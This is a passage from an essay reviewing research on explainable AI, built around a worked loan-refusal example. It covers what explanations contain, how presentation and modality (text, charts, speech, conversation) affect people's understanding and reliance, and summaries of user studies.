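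The list also dates from 2023 and has no separate category for mechanistic explanations, which describe the internal structures that drive a model's behaviour. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) includes two such methods, circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders, but recommends them only for developers. It recommends counterfactuals for people who use a model's output at work, such as a banker, and for people whose lives the output affects, such as a customer. It assigns feature-importance methods such as LIME and SHAP to developers and auditors. This advice rests on an argument about each group's goals rather than on a comparison of how well people did with each kind of content. If the advice is right, the applicant should receive a counterfactual instead of the three contributions.

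### Information and other kinds of help

Lai and colleagues use a broader category than descriptors, "AI assistance elements", which covers everything a system can offer someone making a decision. They divide these elements into four groups: predictions, information about predictions, information about the model and its training data, and other features that affect the user's experience or control.

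The first three groups largely match the descriptors. Visser and colleagues list the input separately. Lai and colleagues do not, presumably because the person already has it as part of the task, but they give documentation its own entry, which can include how developers built a model and its intended use.

The fourth group has no counterpart among the descriptors. For example, a lender might require its officers to write down their own decision before they see the score, make them wait 30 seconds for it, or let them correct the model. None of this describes the model, but it could change how much the officers rely on it. Two studies that show people the same content may therefore get different results if only one asks for a decision first.

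In some studies, participants learn after each decision whether they or the model were right. This feedback is harder to classify than the other elements in this group. Lai and colleagues treat it as part of the workflow, but it is also information about the model's performance. After fifty cases, a loan officer could estimate the model's accuracy without seeing a figure. On the broad definition, this feedback should therefore count as content too.

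### Six properties of content

The same descriptor can be good or bad. Nauta and colleagues assign six of their twelve properties to the content of an explanation.

The first two are correctness, or "nothing but the truth", and completeness, or "the whole truth". If the lender told the applicant only that her debts had lowered her score by 14 points, that would be correct but incomplete, because 50 − 14 is 36 and her score is 50. Adding the other two contributions gives the correct score. Nauta and colleagues call this output-completeness, the extent to which an explanation accounts for the model's output. An output-complete explanation can still be incorrect. For example, the total would be the same if the lender attributed the 14-point loss to her postcode, which the model doesn't use.

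Reasoning-completeness is the extent to which an explanation describes the model's internal workings. The full points table is also complete in this sense. If the lender used a neural network and an explanation method produced the same three contributions, those contributions would account for the score without showing how the network calculated it. Completeness is not always desirable, because a complete account of a large network would be far too long to read.

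Consistency means that identical inputs have identical explanations. Suppose the lender uses a method that relies on random variations of the input. If the method is run twice on the same file and debts contribute −14 the first time and −9 the second, it is inconsistent. For methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, consistency also means that two models with the same output for every possible input should have the same explanation. This makes sense for an explanation of behaviour, but a mechanistic explanation would have to differ if the two models worked differently inside.

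Continuity means that similar inputs have similar explanations. Another applicant who owes $14,100 and is otherwise the same would score 49.9 if the table counted fractions. An explanation that gave her debts a contribution of −14.1 would satisfy continuity, but one that named her time in the job as the main factor would not. The property applies where the model's responses are nearly identical, and it is less clear whether they are near the threshold. Applicants with 59.9 and 60 points have almost the same score but opposite decisions, so whether their explanations should be similar depends on whether they are meant to explain the score or the decision.

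Contrastivity concerns comparison with other possible results. The three contributions explain why the score is 50, but to see why she didn't get the loan, the applicant also needs to know that approval requires 60 points. An explanation also fails if it doesn't distinguish between cases, for instance if the lender tells every applicant, approved or not, that it considered their income, debts and employment.

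Covariate complexity is about the features, or covariates, in the explanation. They should mean something to the reader and not interact in complicated ways. If a model used 24 monthly balances, the lender could add up their contributions and call the total "debts", even though the model has no such feature. This would be easier to understand but less complete, because it would hide whether the applicant had owed the same amount for two years or borrowed most of it last month.

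### Two true accounts of one refusal

Even correct explanations of the same decision can lead people to different conclusions about what to do. According to the contributions, the applicant's debts were the largest factor in her score and the only one that lowered it, so she might conclude that she should pay them off.

The applicant needs ten more points, and under the lender's table any one of these changes would have been enough:

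- debts of $4,000 instead of $14,000;
- an income of $90,000 instead of $40,000;
- eight years in her job instead of three;
- a guarantor.

All four counterfactuals are true of the model. If an explanation method looked for the change easiest for her to make, it might return only the last one: "With a guarantor, you would have got the loan." That explanation names a factor that contributed nothing to her score and does not mention her debts. She might then think the lender had refused her because she had no guarantor.

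Both accounts are faithful to the model, but they serve different purposes. The contributions help an officer check whether the model weighted the file's contents sensibly, while the counterfactual gives the applicant something to do. However, to find the easiest change, a method needs some way to compare $10,000 of debt with five years in a job. The lender's model doesn't include one, so the developer has to supply it. For an applicant with no family or wealthy friends, finding a guarantor could be the hardest of the four changes.

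A study that compares these explanations would therefore have to define "better". Participants should be better at identifying the factor that affected the score most if they have read the contributions, and better at saying how the applicant could get the loan if they have read the counterfactual, because each answer follows almost directly from the explanation.

### Experiments that vary the content

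Visser and colleagues report that studies most often test a descriptor by showing it to participants in one condition and leaving it out in another. The participants who see it then have more to read as well as different information. Studies that vary the level of detail or combine several descriptors have the same problem. Comparing two descriptors with each other can reduce it.

A study of meals by Buçinca and colleagues compared explanations that showed similar meals with explanations that listed ingredients. When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was 15 percentage points higher with the similar meals. The explanations differed in both content (examples or features) and format (photographs or a list), and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. People may have done better because they could compare the fat in several meals, or because pictures of food are easier to judge than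 words.

A fairer comparison would at least keep the model the same. Wang and Yin drew several kinds of content from logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum of features. In the classification by Lai and colleagues, these include the importance of features for one prediction, their global importance, similar cases and counterfactuals. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or whether spruce-fir forest covered an area of land, and made their own prediction before they saw the model's. With the model held constant, differences between conditions need not come from differences in model accuracy. The format is harder to control, because feature importance is a single number for each feature, while a similar case is a whole additional record.

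The best content also depends on what people have to judge. Dodge and colleagues compared how well several kinds of explanation helped people judge the fairness of a model that predicted reoffending. Liao and colleagues report that none of them was best throughout. One explanation showed whether the prediction would have been different if only the defendant's race had changed. This is direct evidence of one kind of unfairness, but it would be of little use for judging whether the prediction was accurate. In another study by Harrison and colleagues, showing false positive rates alongside accuracy helped people judge fairness.

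Recent results on adding reasons to an AI's answer vary just as much. In the two 2026 studies by Cohen and colleagues, reasons hardly changed accuracy on visual puzzles but raised it by 24 percentage points on logic questions. The tasks, explanations and procedures all differed, so the results do not show which of them mattered.

To isolate the effect of content, a researcher could show one group of loan officers the sentence "Her debts lowered her score by 14 points" and another group "A guarantor would have raised her score by 10 points." Both sentences are true, written and about the same length. If the groups made different decisions about the same applicant, the content would be the most likely reason, although the result would apply only to those two facts in that wording.

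## Separating content from presentation

A bar chart of the applicant's three contributions and a sentence that lists them can differ in content as well as form. The chart's designer has to choose an order, a scale and colours, and the writer of the sentence has to decide whether to use the word "because". Some of these choices only make the explanation easier or harder to read, while others change what the applicant can learn from it.

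### Where researchers draw the line

Researchers distinguished content from presentation before most of today's explanation methods existed. Nakatsu and Benbasat (2003), in *Improving the explanatory power of knowledge-based systems*, studied programs that give advice by applying stored expert knowledge. They considered two ways to improve the programs' explanations, adding content (texts about the principles behind a recommendation) and changing the interface.

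DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, later made a similar division for machine learning between generating an explanation and presenting it through a user interface. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues describe this division in *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a review of research on such interfaces, and complain that developers often treat presentation as secondary.

A finer division is becoming more common. Sokol and Vogt, in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, distinguish an explanation's content from its presentation format and its provision mechanism, citing Gregor and Benbasat's 1999 article *Explanations from intelligent systems* among other work. The format is the form the content takes, such as a chart or a sentence, and the provision mechanism is how the explanation reaches the user. For example, the lender might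 send the contributions with every refusal, or show them only to applicants who click on "Why?"

Sokol and Vogt's own scheme divides a whole system into three kinds of component. The technical building blocks are the model and the algorithms that extract information from it. The artefacts are what the user sees. Communication protocols connect the two, for instance by determining what happens when the applicant asks a follow-up question. Because they count content as part of the artefact, their scheme mainly separates the calculation from everything on the screen, and so groups the choice of which results to show with the choice of colours.

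Different explanation methods can produce the same kind of artefact, which Sokol and Vogt warn may confuse people. A bar chart of SHAP's results can look exactly like one of LIME's, although the two methods calculate each feature's contribution differently.

Nauta and colleagues place three of their twelve properties under presentation:

- Compactness is the size of the explanation, which should be short, sparse and free of repetition because people can take in only so much.
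- Composition is the format, organisation and structure of the explanation, or how it explains something rather than what it explains. Good composition includes using suitable terms and avoiding circular explanations.
- Confidence is whether the explanation includes information about probability, and how accurate that information is. This can concern the prediction ("72% certain") or the explanation itself ("your debts probably cost you between 12 and 16 points").

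Confidence fits awkwardly under presentation because the 72% is a fact about the prediction, and an applicant who hasn't been given it could not work it out from a better layout. Composition also partly concerns content. "We refused the loan because you did not qualify" is a poor explanation because it lacks information, and no change of format would fix that. Nauta and colleagues sort each property only by its "most prominent dimension", which leaves room for such overlaps. A third group of properties, concerning the user, covers how relevant the explanation is to the user's needs, how well it agrees with what they already believe, and whether they can control it. This places interactivity outside presentation, even though a designer has to build it into the interface.

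Schlicker and Langer's cues, the observable pieces of information from which users judge a system, can be either content or presentation. A loan officer might trust the lender's model because it is 85% accurate or because its charts look professional. Visser and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness, the property of a system that justifies trusting it. Better-looking charts could raise the officer's trust without changing the model's trustworthiness. Researchers can use the idea of a cue to describe what influenced the officer, but not to decide whether two screens have the same content, because an accuracy figure and a typeface can both be cues.

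### Informational equivalence

A test for this comes from research on problem solving. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, wanted to know why diagrams help people with physics and geometry. They define two relations:

- Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer all the information in each one from the other.
- They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, every inference that is quick and easy from the information explicit in one is also quick and easy from the information explicit in the other.

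Two informationally equivalent versions of an explanation have the same content and differ only in presentation. If a reader can infer something from one version but not the other, the content differs as well.

Larkin and Simon compare a set of points listed in a table of coordinates with the same points plotted on a graph. The information is the same, but people readily recognise a smooth curve or a maximum on the graph and not in the table. An earlier example of Simon's concerns a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide. Anyone who draws the figure can see that a line between the midpoints of the long sides crosses the diagonal inside the rectangle, but proving this from the verbal description takes work.

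According to Larkin and Simon, most of the difference in effort between using a list and using a diagram comes from searching for information and recognising it. Someone using a list may have to read all of it to find two facts that belong together, while a diagram often has them side by side. Once the reader has found and recognised them, drawing the conclusion takes about as much work in either form.

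Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, objects that a representation is easy or hard only relative to a way of using it. On his reading, Simon's account describes a representation by the operations that are fast on it, so it can be used to compare only "representations together with a particular way of using them". Larkin and Simon's own examples support him. A chess expert immediately sees an open file, a line of empty squares running towards the opponent's side, where a beginner sees only separate empty squares. They also note that physics students who have not learned to reason from diagrams find them largely useless. A bar chart of contributions may likewise be quick to read for a data scientist and slow for a loan applicant.

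What a reader can infer also depends on what the reader already knows. An officer who has the lender's points table and the applicant's file can work out that the applicant's debts of $14,000 lowered her score by 14 points. Showing this on the officer's screen would save some effort but add no information, whereas it would be new to the applicant, who has never seen the points table. Researchers who apply the test to an explanation therefore have to specify the reader and everything else that reader has been able to see.

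### One refusal in three forms

The lender could give the applicant her contributions in a table:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Start | 50 |
| Income | +8 |
| Time in the job | +6 |
| Debts | −14 |
| Score | 50 |

It could also draw a bar for each contribution, with gains on the right and losses on the left, write the number next to each bar, and put the starting value and the score underneath. Or it could write: "You started with 50 points. Your income added 8 and your time in the job added 6. Your debts took away 14, which left you with 50."

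The applicant could reconstruct any of these versions from either of the others, apart from incidental details such as the exact wording, so they are informationally equivalent. However, some conclusions take more effort to draw from one version than from another. For example, her income and time in the job together added 14 points, exactly what her debts took away. If the chart placed the two gains end to end above the loss, both rows would be the same length and she would see the match at once. With the sentence, she would have to add 8 and 6 and compare the total with the 14 points lost.

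The easiest form also depends on the question. Sokol and Vogt point out that a digital clock is better for reading the exact time, while an analogue clock makes it easier to keep track of intervals. Similarly, a table suits an applicant who wants to check the lender's arithmetic, and a chart suits one who wants to know what mattered most. The difference between forms is small with three contributions, but few people would finish reading a sentence that listed forty.

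The bar chart is equivalent to the table only if the numbers appear next to the bars. Without them, the applicant might read the bar for her debts as 13 points or 15, and could no longer reconstruct the table.

### Changes that look harmless

Suppose the lender lists only the two largest contributions, debts (−14) and income (+8). An applicant who knows that everyone starts with 50 points and that she also ended with 50 can work out that something else added 6, because 50 − 14 + 8 is 44. She cannot tell that it was her time in the job, or even whether it was one factor or several, so shortening the list has removed content. Deleting a sentence that only restates the table would remove no information. Compactness therefore covers some changes that affect only the reader's effort and others that affect what the reader can infer.

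Leaving things out may still be the right decision. Sokol and Vogt mention underground railway maps, which show stops and connections but not true distances or directions. Passengers can plan a journey with such a map, but they might misjudge whether walking would be quicker.

**Rounding.** If the lender rounds each contribution to the nearest ten, the applicant gets 10 points for her income, 10 for her time in the job and −10 for her debts:

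50 + 10 + 10 − 10 = 60

According to this sum, she has reached the threshold and should get the loan. Rounding to the nearest five would give the correct total, 50 + 10 + 5 − 15 = 50, but she still couldn't recover the exact contributions. Writing −14 instead of −14.0 loses no information if the lender awards only whole points.

**Ordering.** When the lender shows the numbers, sorting the contributions by size doesn't change what the applicant can infer about the model, because she could sort them herself. If the lender removes the numbers and leaves "debts, income, time in the job", the order is the only sign of which factor mattered most. But this list, sorted by size, is also in alphabetical order, so she learns the ranking only if the lender says how it sorted the list.

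**Choosing a colour scale.** Suppose the lender colours each factor and uses the darkest red for the largest loss in each application. The applicant's 14-point loss would be dark red, but so would a 2-point loss for someone with no larger one, so readers couldn't use the colours to compare the two applications. A single scale for all applicants would allow such comparisons, but a 2-point loss might be too pale to notice. The choice of scale changes what a reader can infer unless the lender also gives the numbers or a key for each application.

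"We refused the loan because of your debts" suggests that the applicant would have got the loan without them. This is true for her, since she would have scored 64 points. Another applicant has 2 points for his income, 1 for his time in the job and −3 for his debts. He also scores 50, and his debts are also the largest factor, but without them he would have scored 53 and still been refused. "Because of your debts" would therefore mislead him. "Your debts lowered your score by 3 points" doesn't imply that he would have got the loan without them. If the lender also gives him the other figures and the threshold, he can check whether the "because" is justified.

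### Word length and highlighted text

Presentation can also mislead people even when they can see all the information. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with highlighted words. Fifty crowdworkers each read 150 sentences from English reviews. The researchers told them that an AI was judging whether the sentences were positive or negative, and that redder words had influenced the AI more. Participants rated how important one randomly chosen word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7.

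This experiment did not use a machine-learning model. Schuff and colleagues assigned the colours at random to learn how people interpret a shade of red, whatever the reason for it. No shade has a correct rating, so they used a statistical model to estimate how much the ratings changed with other features of the words and sentences, accounting for the colour and each participant's rating habits.

Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings, so participants were paying attention to the explanation. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight characters, and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that ratings rose because longer words have larger coloured boxes. Participants also gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences and higher ratings later in the session.

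Ratings were also higher for strongly positive or negative words, regardless of colour. Participants seem to have confused what was important to the AI with what would have been important to them. One rated a red full stop only 3 because they didn't see why punctuation would matter. Participants also seem to have drawn a sharp line between very pale words and words that looked uncoloured, although the scores behind the colours had no such break.

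Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, still using random colours. Word length, sentence length and position in the session again affected the ratings, although the effect of word length levelled off only after about 15 characters. Word length also had an effect in a third study, where the researchers used integrated gradients, a feature-attribution method, to explain a real sentiment classifier to 60 people.

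In the third study, Schuff and colleagues also tested two remedies. Each participant saw 50 sentences with the original colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bar charts. To correct the colours, the researchers used their statistical model to estimate where people would overrate or underrate a word, then adjusted its colour to compensate. The correction reduced the drift in ratings over the session and the bar charts removed the influence of word length, but neither remedy dealt with all the distortions.

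The colour correction is hard to classify as either content or presentation. It changes the display so that people's impressions come closer to the model's scores, but the colours then no longer represent those scores directly. A reader who worked back from the corrected colours to the scores without knowing the correction would get them wrong.

The same five researchers ran a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), with 100 crowdworkers and 150 sentences from Wikipedia. Of the workers, 64 saw random colours and 36 saw SHAP values from BART, a language model that was supposedly checking facts. Word length affected the ratings in both groups, which makes it the most consistent of these findings, although all the evidence comes from one team.

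Jacovi and colleagues also found that the colour of one word affects how people read the words next to it. In the group with random colours, when a moderately coloured word followed another word from the same phrase, as "York" follows "New", people tended to rate it closer to the colour of that first word. Neighbours outside the phrase tended to have the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important beside a darker one. With SHAP values, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead. Jacovi and colleagues claim only that such effects exist in one common setting, and the disagreement between their two experiments supports this caution. Their results still cast doubt on the assumption that people judge each word in a highlighted text separately.

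### Layout and interactivity

Layout can make a feature look more important than it is. Sokol and Vogt cite earlier work in which drawings of decision trees misled people into choosing the feature at the root, where the tree starts, as the most important.

Suppose another lender uses a small decision tree that first divides applicants into employees and self-employed people. It then refuses employees who owe more than $12,000 and self-employed people who owe more than $10,000. The applicant owes $14,000, which is over both limits, so her type of employment made no difference. A drawing of the tree would still have employment at the top. The lender could instead write out one rule for each group, which would be informationally equivalent to the drawing. A reader might still pay more attention to employment if each rule began with it, but it would not appear in a single box at the top of the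 page.

Researchers comparing formats often change the content by accident. Cappuccio, Fadda and colleagues (2024), in *FIPER*, compared three ways of showing a rule that explains a prediction about credit risk. Their participants were 15 master's students in data science, and each of them used all three versions:

- the raw text from the explanation method, with conditions such as "purpose=car (new)>0.78", which means that the loan is for a new car;
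- a row of graphical blocks, with one condition in each block;
- the team's own chart, which marks the conditions of the rule on a list of features.

The raw text and the blocks differ almost only in format, but the chart also shows the SHAP importance of each feature and the distribution of its values in the data. For each prediction, participants answered three questions, including which condition in the rule was most relevant. The chart sorts the features by importance, while the rule contains no ranking. If participants answered this question better with the chart, the extra information alone could explain the difference. Asking them to list the features in the rule is a fairer test, because all three versions contain the answer.

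Users can also interact with the chart by hiding features that don't appear in the rule or moving the pointer over a feature to see exact figures, such as the median. Hiding features changes only the effort of reading, since one click brings them back. The exact figures are content, but only people who move the pointer see them. Two participants in the same condition may therefore have seen different information, and researchers can find out only if they record which figures each participant viewed.

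Other interactive tools add content every time someone uses them. If the lender gave the applicant a slider for her debts, she could find out after a few tries that each $1,000 of debt lowers her score by one point, which she could not learn from the list of contributions. A study that compared the list with the slider would test both the extra information and the interactivity. To test interactivity alone, researchers could replace the list with a printed table of scores for debts across the slider's range.

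In *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio and colleagues treat adaptability as equally fundamental to these interfaces. An adaptive interface changes automatically to suit different users or tasks. For example, it might show a loan officer all three contributions and an applicant only the largest. If it does this during an experiment, participants in the same condition may receive different content.

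### How far the split holds

Larkin and Simon's test works well for comparing two finished versions of an explanation, such as a table and a bar chart. A researcher can give the chart to a colleague who has the same background knowledge as the participants but hasn't seen the table, and ask them to reconstruct the table. If the colleague can't, the two versions differ in content, even if their designer intended them to have the same content.

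Design decisions are harder to sort into content and presentation in advance. The order of the factors and the use of colour are matters of presentation when the numbers are shown, but they carry content when the numbers are left out. Selection and rounding are decisions about how to show a method's results, yet they usually change what the reader can infer. Sokol and Vogt's distinction between the calculation and the artefact is easier to apply, but it doesn't separate content from presentation, because much of the content depends on decisions about the artefact.

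A more important limit of the test for studies with people is that Larkin and Simon's definitions cover what readers can infer and how easily, but not the mistakes they make. Someone reading a heat map of words can see every colour clearly and still overestimate a word's importance because it is long. If two formats carry the same information but have different effects, a researcher has good evidence that presentation caused the difference, but cannot assume that both groups formed the same beliefs about the model. If the lender coloured the names of the factors, the applicant might overestimate the 6 points for "time in the job" because those words take up more space than "income".

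## Modality: text, pictures, speech and conversation

If the lender read the applicant her three contributions over the phone, the space that "time in the job" takes up on a screen would no longer matter, but she couldn't look back at the first number after hearing the third. Researchers call this a change of modality. They also use the word for several other changes, which makes their results hard to compare.

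### What researchers mean by modality

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) treats modality as the sensory channel, so an explanation is either spoken or visual, and a printed sentence and a bar chart are both visual. Zhang and colleagues define modality as the medium of an explanation. They separate text from graphics because the two are different systems of signs, even though people see both. They also describe another team's taxonomy, in which modality means whether an explanation is static or interactive.

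Some researchers combine these senses. Dhar and colleagues list numerical, visual, textual and interactive explanations as four modalities, although a chart with numbers and a slider would fit at least three. In *FIPER*, Cappuccio and colleagues call the outputs of the three tools they compared "explanation modalities". Visser and colleagues use "interface modality" for a category that includes researchers who give participants feedback and explanations, and also refer to the modality of a model's training data.

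Modality here means the channel or sign system that carries the content, such as written text, graphics or speech. Conversation is not a modality in this sense, because people can converse in writing or aloud.

These differences matter to anyone who pools studies to find out whether visual explanations work better than others. The sentence "Your debts lowered your score by 14 points" would count as visual in a study that compared it with speech, but as non-visual in a study that compared it with a chart. A pooled analysis could therefore count results for the same sentence as evidence both for and against visual explanations.

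The other senses of "modality" cause different errors. If a reviewer counts interactive tools as a modality, people appear to benefit from the form when they benefit from the extra facts they find with a slider. The chart in *FIPER* had more content than the plain rule, so pooling that study under "modality" would mix an effect of content with the effect of form. If a researcher explains the system in person, participants may respond to the researcher's authority as well as to speech.

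### How often researchers have studied each modality

Three reviews give counts. Visser and colleagues covered studies of trust in AI. Zhang and colleagues coded the 85 articles in their review that described an explanation's design. *Explanation User Interfaces*, by Cappuccio and colleagues, covered 146 papers published since 2013.

| Modality | Visser and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Cappuccio and colleagues |
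|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 45 | No total | 50, plus 6 for "natural language" |
| Pictures and graphics | 28, including video | No total | 76 |
| Video | Counted with graphics | 3 | 1 |
| Speech or other audio | No total | 1 | 3 |
| Objects to touch | No category | No category | 2 |
| Other | No category | No category | 2 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. For instance, Cappuccio and colleagues separate "text" from "natural language", although a written sentence is both. Zhang and colleagues give no totals for text and graphics but report that a considerable number of designs used two modalities, most often graphics with text.

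Text is the most common modality in the first review, and graphics are the most common in the third. The way papers were selected may partly explain this difference. Many of the trust studies simulated the model, and a researcher who scripts an explanation can simply write a sentence. Cappuccio and colleagues accepted only papers with an explanation algorithm, and these algorithms often produce numbers that are easy to plot.

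All the reviews suggest that spoken explanations are rare, and the only ones Zhang and colleagues found came from a pair of smart glasses. Ma concludes that there is too little research on modality to know when designers should combine several forms.

Cappuccio and colleagues observe that designers seem to prefer combining text and visuals, and suggest that these combinations may therefore be the most effective. But this preference only shows what designers choose to build, and an experiment is needed to test whether the combinations work.

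### Text, charts and a synthetic voice

*Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) reports one of the few experiments with text, graphics and speech. Each of the 375 participants rated the credibility of four internet claims on a scale from 1 to 100. The claims came from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact, and the researchers had sorted them into four bands, from "not credible" (up to 25) to "credible" (above 75). Each participant saw one claim from each band.

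The system's explanation followed a template. It began with a verdict, such as "The system believes this claim to be somewhat credible", then gave the probability that the claim was true, the number of web articles for and against it, and the average credibility of the sources. One group read this text. Another heard a speech program read it aloud. A third saw a bar chart of the probability, a pie chart of the articles and a bar chart of the sources' credibility. A fourth group received the charts with the text, a fifth received the charts with the recording, and a control group received no help from the system.

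| What participants received | Number of people | Claims rated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the system | 80 | 34.1% |
| Charts | 57 | 38.6% |
| Text | 62 | 47.2% |
| Text and charts | 61 | 49.6% |
| Speech and charts | 57 | 55.3% |
| Speech | 58 | 55.6% |

Charts alone were the only version that did not do significantly better than the control condition. Robbemond and colleagues conclude that text and speech are more effective than graphics, and that charts help only when combined with text or speech.

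However, the content was not quite the same, because the charts, as described, left out the verdict. Readers and listeners received it in the first sentence, while participants who saw the charts could have worked it out from the probability if they knew where the bands began and ended. The charts might have done as well as the text with the heading "Somewhat credible". The experiment therefore doesn't show that people understand charts less well than sentences.

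Text and speech make a better comparison because the wording was identical. People who heard the explanation rated 8.4 percentage points more claims correctly than people who read it. A simple test that treated all 480 ratings in these two groups as independent would give a p-value of about 0.07, but the four ratings from each person are not fully independent, so the evidence is probably weaker. The result is a reason to study speech further, but it is too weak to justify recommending speech over text.

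The system was right about every claim, and its probability fell in the correct band, so anyone who copied the number onto the scale would have been right. Accuracy in this experiment therefore mostly measures how closely people followed the system, and it can't show whether any modality helps them notice a mistake. No group saw the verdict without the supporting figures, so comparisons with the control group test the advice and the explanation together.

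Accuracy across all groups also rose during the session, from 35.5% on the first claim to 63.2% on the fourth. This increase was larger than the difference between the best and worst groups, so some of the gap between modalities might disappear once people are used to the system. Questionnaires about trust and engagement showed no significant differences between the groups.

### Speech when the system can be wrong

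*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* is about systems that retrieve passages of text to answer questions on any subject. People mostly use such systems through voice assistants, but researchers had previously tested the explanations on screens. Participants in the paper's experiment had to decide whether to accept or reject an answer, so it measured appropriate reliance, which the experiment with credibility ratings could not measure.

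Explanations taken from the retrieved passages could help people more than a well-calibrated confidence score, both in speech and on a screen. But the best kind of explanation differed between the two, so a designer who chose an explanation for a voice assistant by testing on a screen could choose the wrong kind. The paper calls the screen a "proxy modality" in this case and warns against relying on it.

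This finding is about how explanations rank within each channel, not whether speech is better or worse than a screen overall. To attribute the change in ranking to the channel alone, researchers would need each explanation to contain the same information in both versions. This is easy to get wrong with retrieved passages. A screen can show a paragraph with the important phrase in bold, but a recording of the paragraph loses the information about which phrase matters.

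### Adding illustrations to text

Wang's University of Amsterdam dissertation, *Is explanation the cure?* (2026), compared explanations that differed in scope as well as modality. The system recommended entertainment such as films. Some explanations were local, some were global, and joint explanations combined the two. In one joint explanation, participants read that algorithms had compared the film with the user's profile and found a 75% fit. Participants saw the explanations either as text only or with illustrations.

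Joint explanations led to the best understanding, both in participants' own ratings and on tests. As text alone, they also modestly improved trust and attitudes to the system, but these gains disappeared when the explanations had illustrations.

The comparison of scope varies the content by design, since a joint explanation contains both kinds of information. The comparison of modality is harder to interpret. The illustrations accompanied the text, so the experiment tests the effect of adding pictures to text and does not show whether pictures or text work better alone. Wang refers to "visual embellishments", which suggests that the pictures carried little information of their own. If so, the content was nearly the same in both versions.

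Finding a significant gain with text but not with illustrated text also does not by itself show that the two versions differ, because one result may fall just inside the significance threshold and the other just outside it.

Wang also recorded eye movements. Participants looked at joint explanations longer than at the others, and those who looked longer understood more. Modality made little difference to viewing time, and viewing time did not predict trust.

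A second experiment used a news recommender and only text. Joint explanations again improved understanding compared with no explanation, but mainly among people who already knew more about AI, were more skilled with it and viewed it more positively.

### What people prefer and what helps them

People do not always perform best with the type of explanation they prefer. Robbemond and colleagues describe an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues (2021) in which participants preferred graphical explanations but were better at identifying the reading time of a news article with textual ones.

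Results on persuasion conflict as well. Ma cites a study in which textual explanations were more persuasive than visual ones. Robbemond and colleagues cite another, by Tsai and Brusilovsky, in which people preferred visual explanations and these were also more persuasive. Tsai and Brusilovsky compared three textual explanations with twelve visual ones, for systems that recommend people to each other. The visual explanations may differ from one another as much as they differ from the text, so the average for each modality depends on which designs the researchers included.

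A more persuasive explanation isn't necessarily better, either. In a study by Yang and colleagues, which Robbemond and colleagues also summarise, several visual designs raised people's trust in a classifier but could also persuade them to accept wrong classifications. Illustrated explanations did not raise trust among Wang's participants, but that was a drawback only if the recommender deserved more trust.

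### Conversation

Chatbots usually present their explanations as text, as did all four chatbots that Zhang and colleagues found. They code "chatbot" as a type of interface, separately from modality. Dashboards, which show several charts or figures on one screen, were more common, and they found 21.

A conversation differs from a dashboard in at least three other ways: the user decides what to ask, the answers arrive one at a time, and the user can ask about an answer. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) studies people who make decisions with a conversational assistant. Keeping the content the same is especially difficult in research on such assistants.

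Suppose the lender gives one group of loan officers a dashboard showing the three contributions to the applicant's score, the model's confidence and a counterfactual about a guarantor. Another group gets a chatbot that can give the same facts. An officer who asks the chatbot only "Why did she score 50?" sees the contributions but doesn't learn that a guarantor would have got her the loan. An officer using the dashboard sees the counterfactual too. The officers therefore receive different explanations even though both systems hold the same information.

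If the officers with the chatbot then made better decisions, it might be because having to ask made them pay more attention, because seeing fewer facts helped them, or because the chatbot's polite answers made them trust the system more. If a language model wrote the replies, the wording and even the facts could also vary between officers.

Researchers can separate some of these effects by saving each conversation and showing it to a matched participant as a fixed text. Both people would read the same words in the same order, but only one would have chosen the questions. A third participant could receive the same facts on a dashboard. Comparing the first two participants would show the effect of asking, and comparing the last two would show the effect of layout and wording. The experiment would still not capture one benefit of conversation, that people can ask about what they personally don't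 understand.

### Why modality might matter

A reader who forgets the first of three contributions can look again, but a listener has to remember it or replay the recording. Speech should therefore work well for short explanations and badly for long ones. In the question-answering studies, the best explanation depended on the channel, which fits this idea, but other differences between channels could produce the same result. In the credibility experiment, the recordings did no worse than the text, but they were only a few sentences long and opened with the verdict, so participants had little to remember.

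Speech may also have the advantage that listeners can't skim. Someone reading the credibility explanation could glance at it and skip to the next claim, whereas someone listening would hear the verdict almost at once. If the listeners really did follow the system more, this could explain why, but that is a guess because nobody measured how much of the explanation participants read or heard.

Reading a chart takes skill. A loan applicant who has never seen a bar chart with negative values may not know that a bar to the left means lost points. The gap between preference and performance in Szymanski and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since people can like a chart but misread it. Text requires skill too, and replacing a chart with a paragraph will not help someone who doesn't know what an algorithm is. In Wang's news experiment, people with little knowledge of AI gained hardly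 anything from a purely textual explanation.

Psychologists disagree more about the effects of combining two modalities than about single ones. According to cognitive load theory, people can hold only a little information in mind at once, and using both sight and hearing can increase the amount. On this view, a chart should work better with speech than with printed text, because people can't look at the text and the chart at the same time. The figures from the credibility experiment are consistent with this, at 55.3% for speech with charts and 49.6% for text with charts. But the gap between speech and text was larger without charts (8.4 points) than with them (5.7 points), so using both senses may not be the reason.

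The same tradition also predicts that pictures can do harm. Split attention occurs when people have to look back and forth between a text and a picture to understand either. Redundancy occurs when they spend effort on a second version of something they already know. Wang proposes both as reasons why illustrations might cancel the benefits of an explanation. The eye-tracking data give these ideas little support, because participants spent about the same time on illustrated and plain explanations, and that time was unrelated to their trust. Illustrations slightly increased total attention without improving how people distributed it.

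### When a second modality helps

Robbemond and colleagues report that combining modalities is effective, while Wang found that adding illustrations removed a benefit. These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the researchers started from different baselines.

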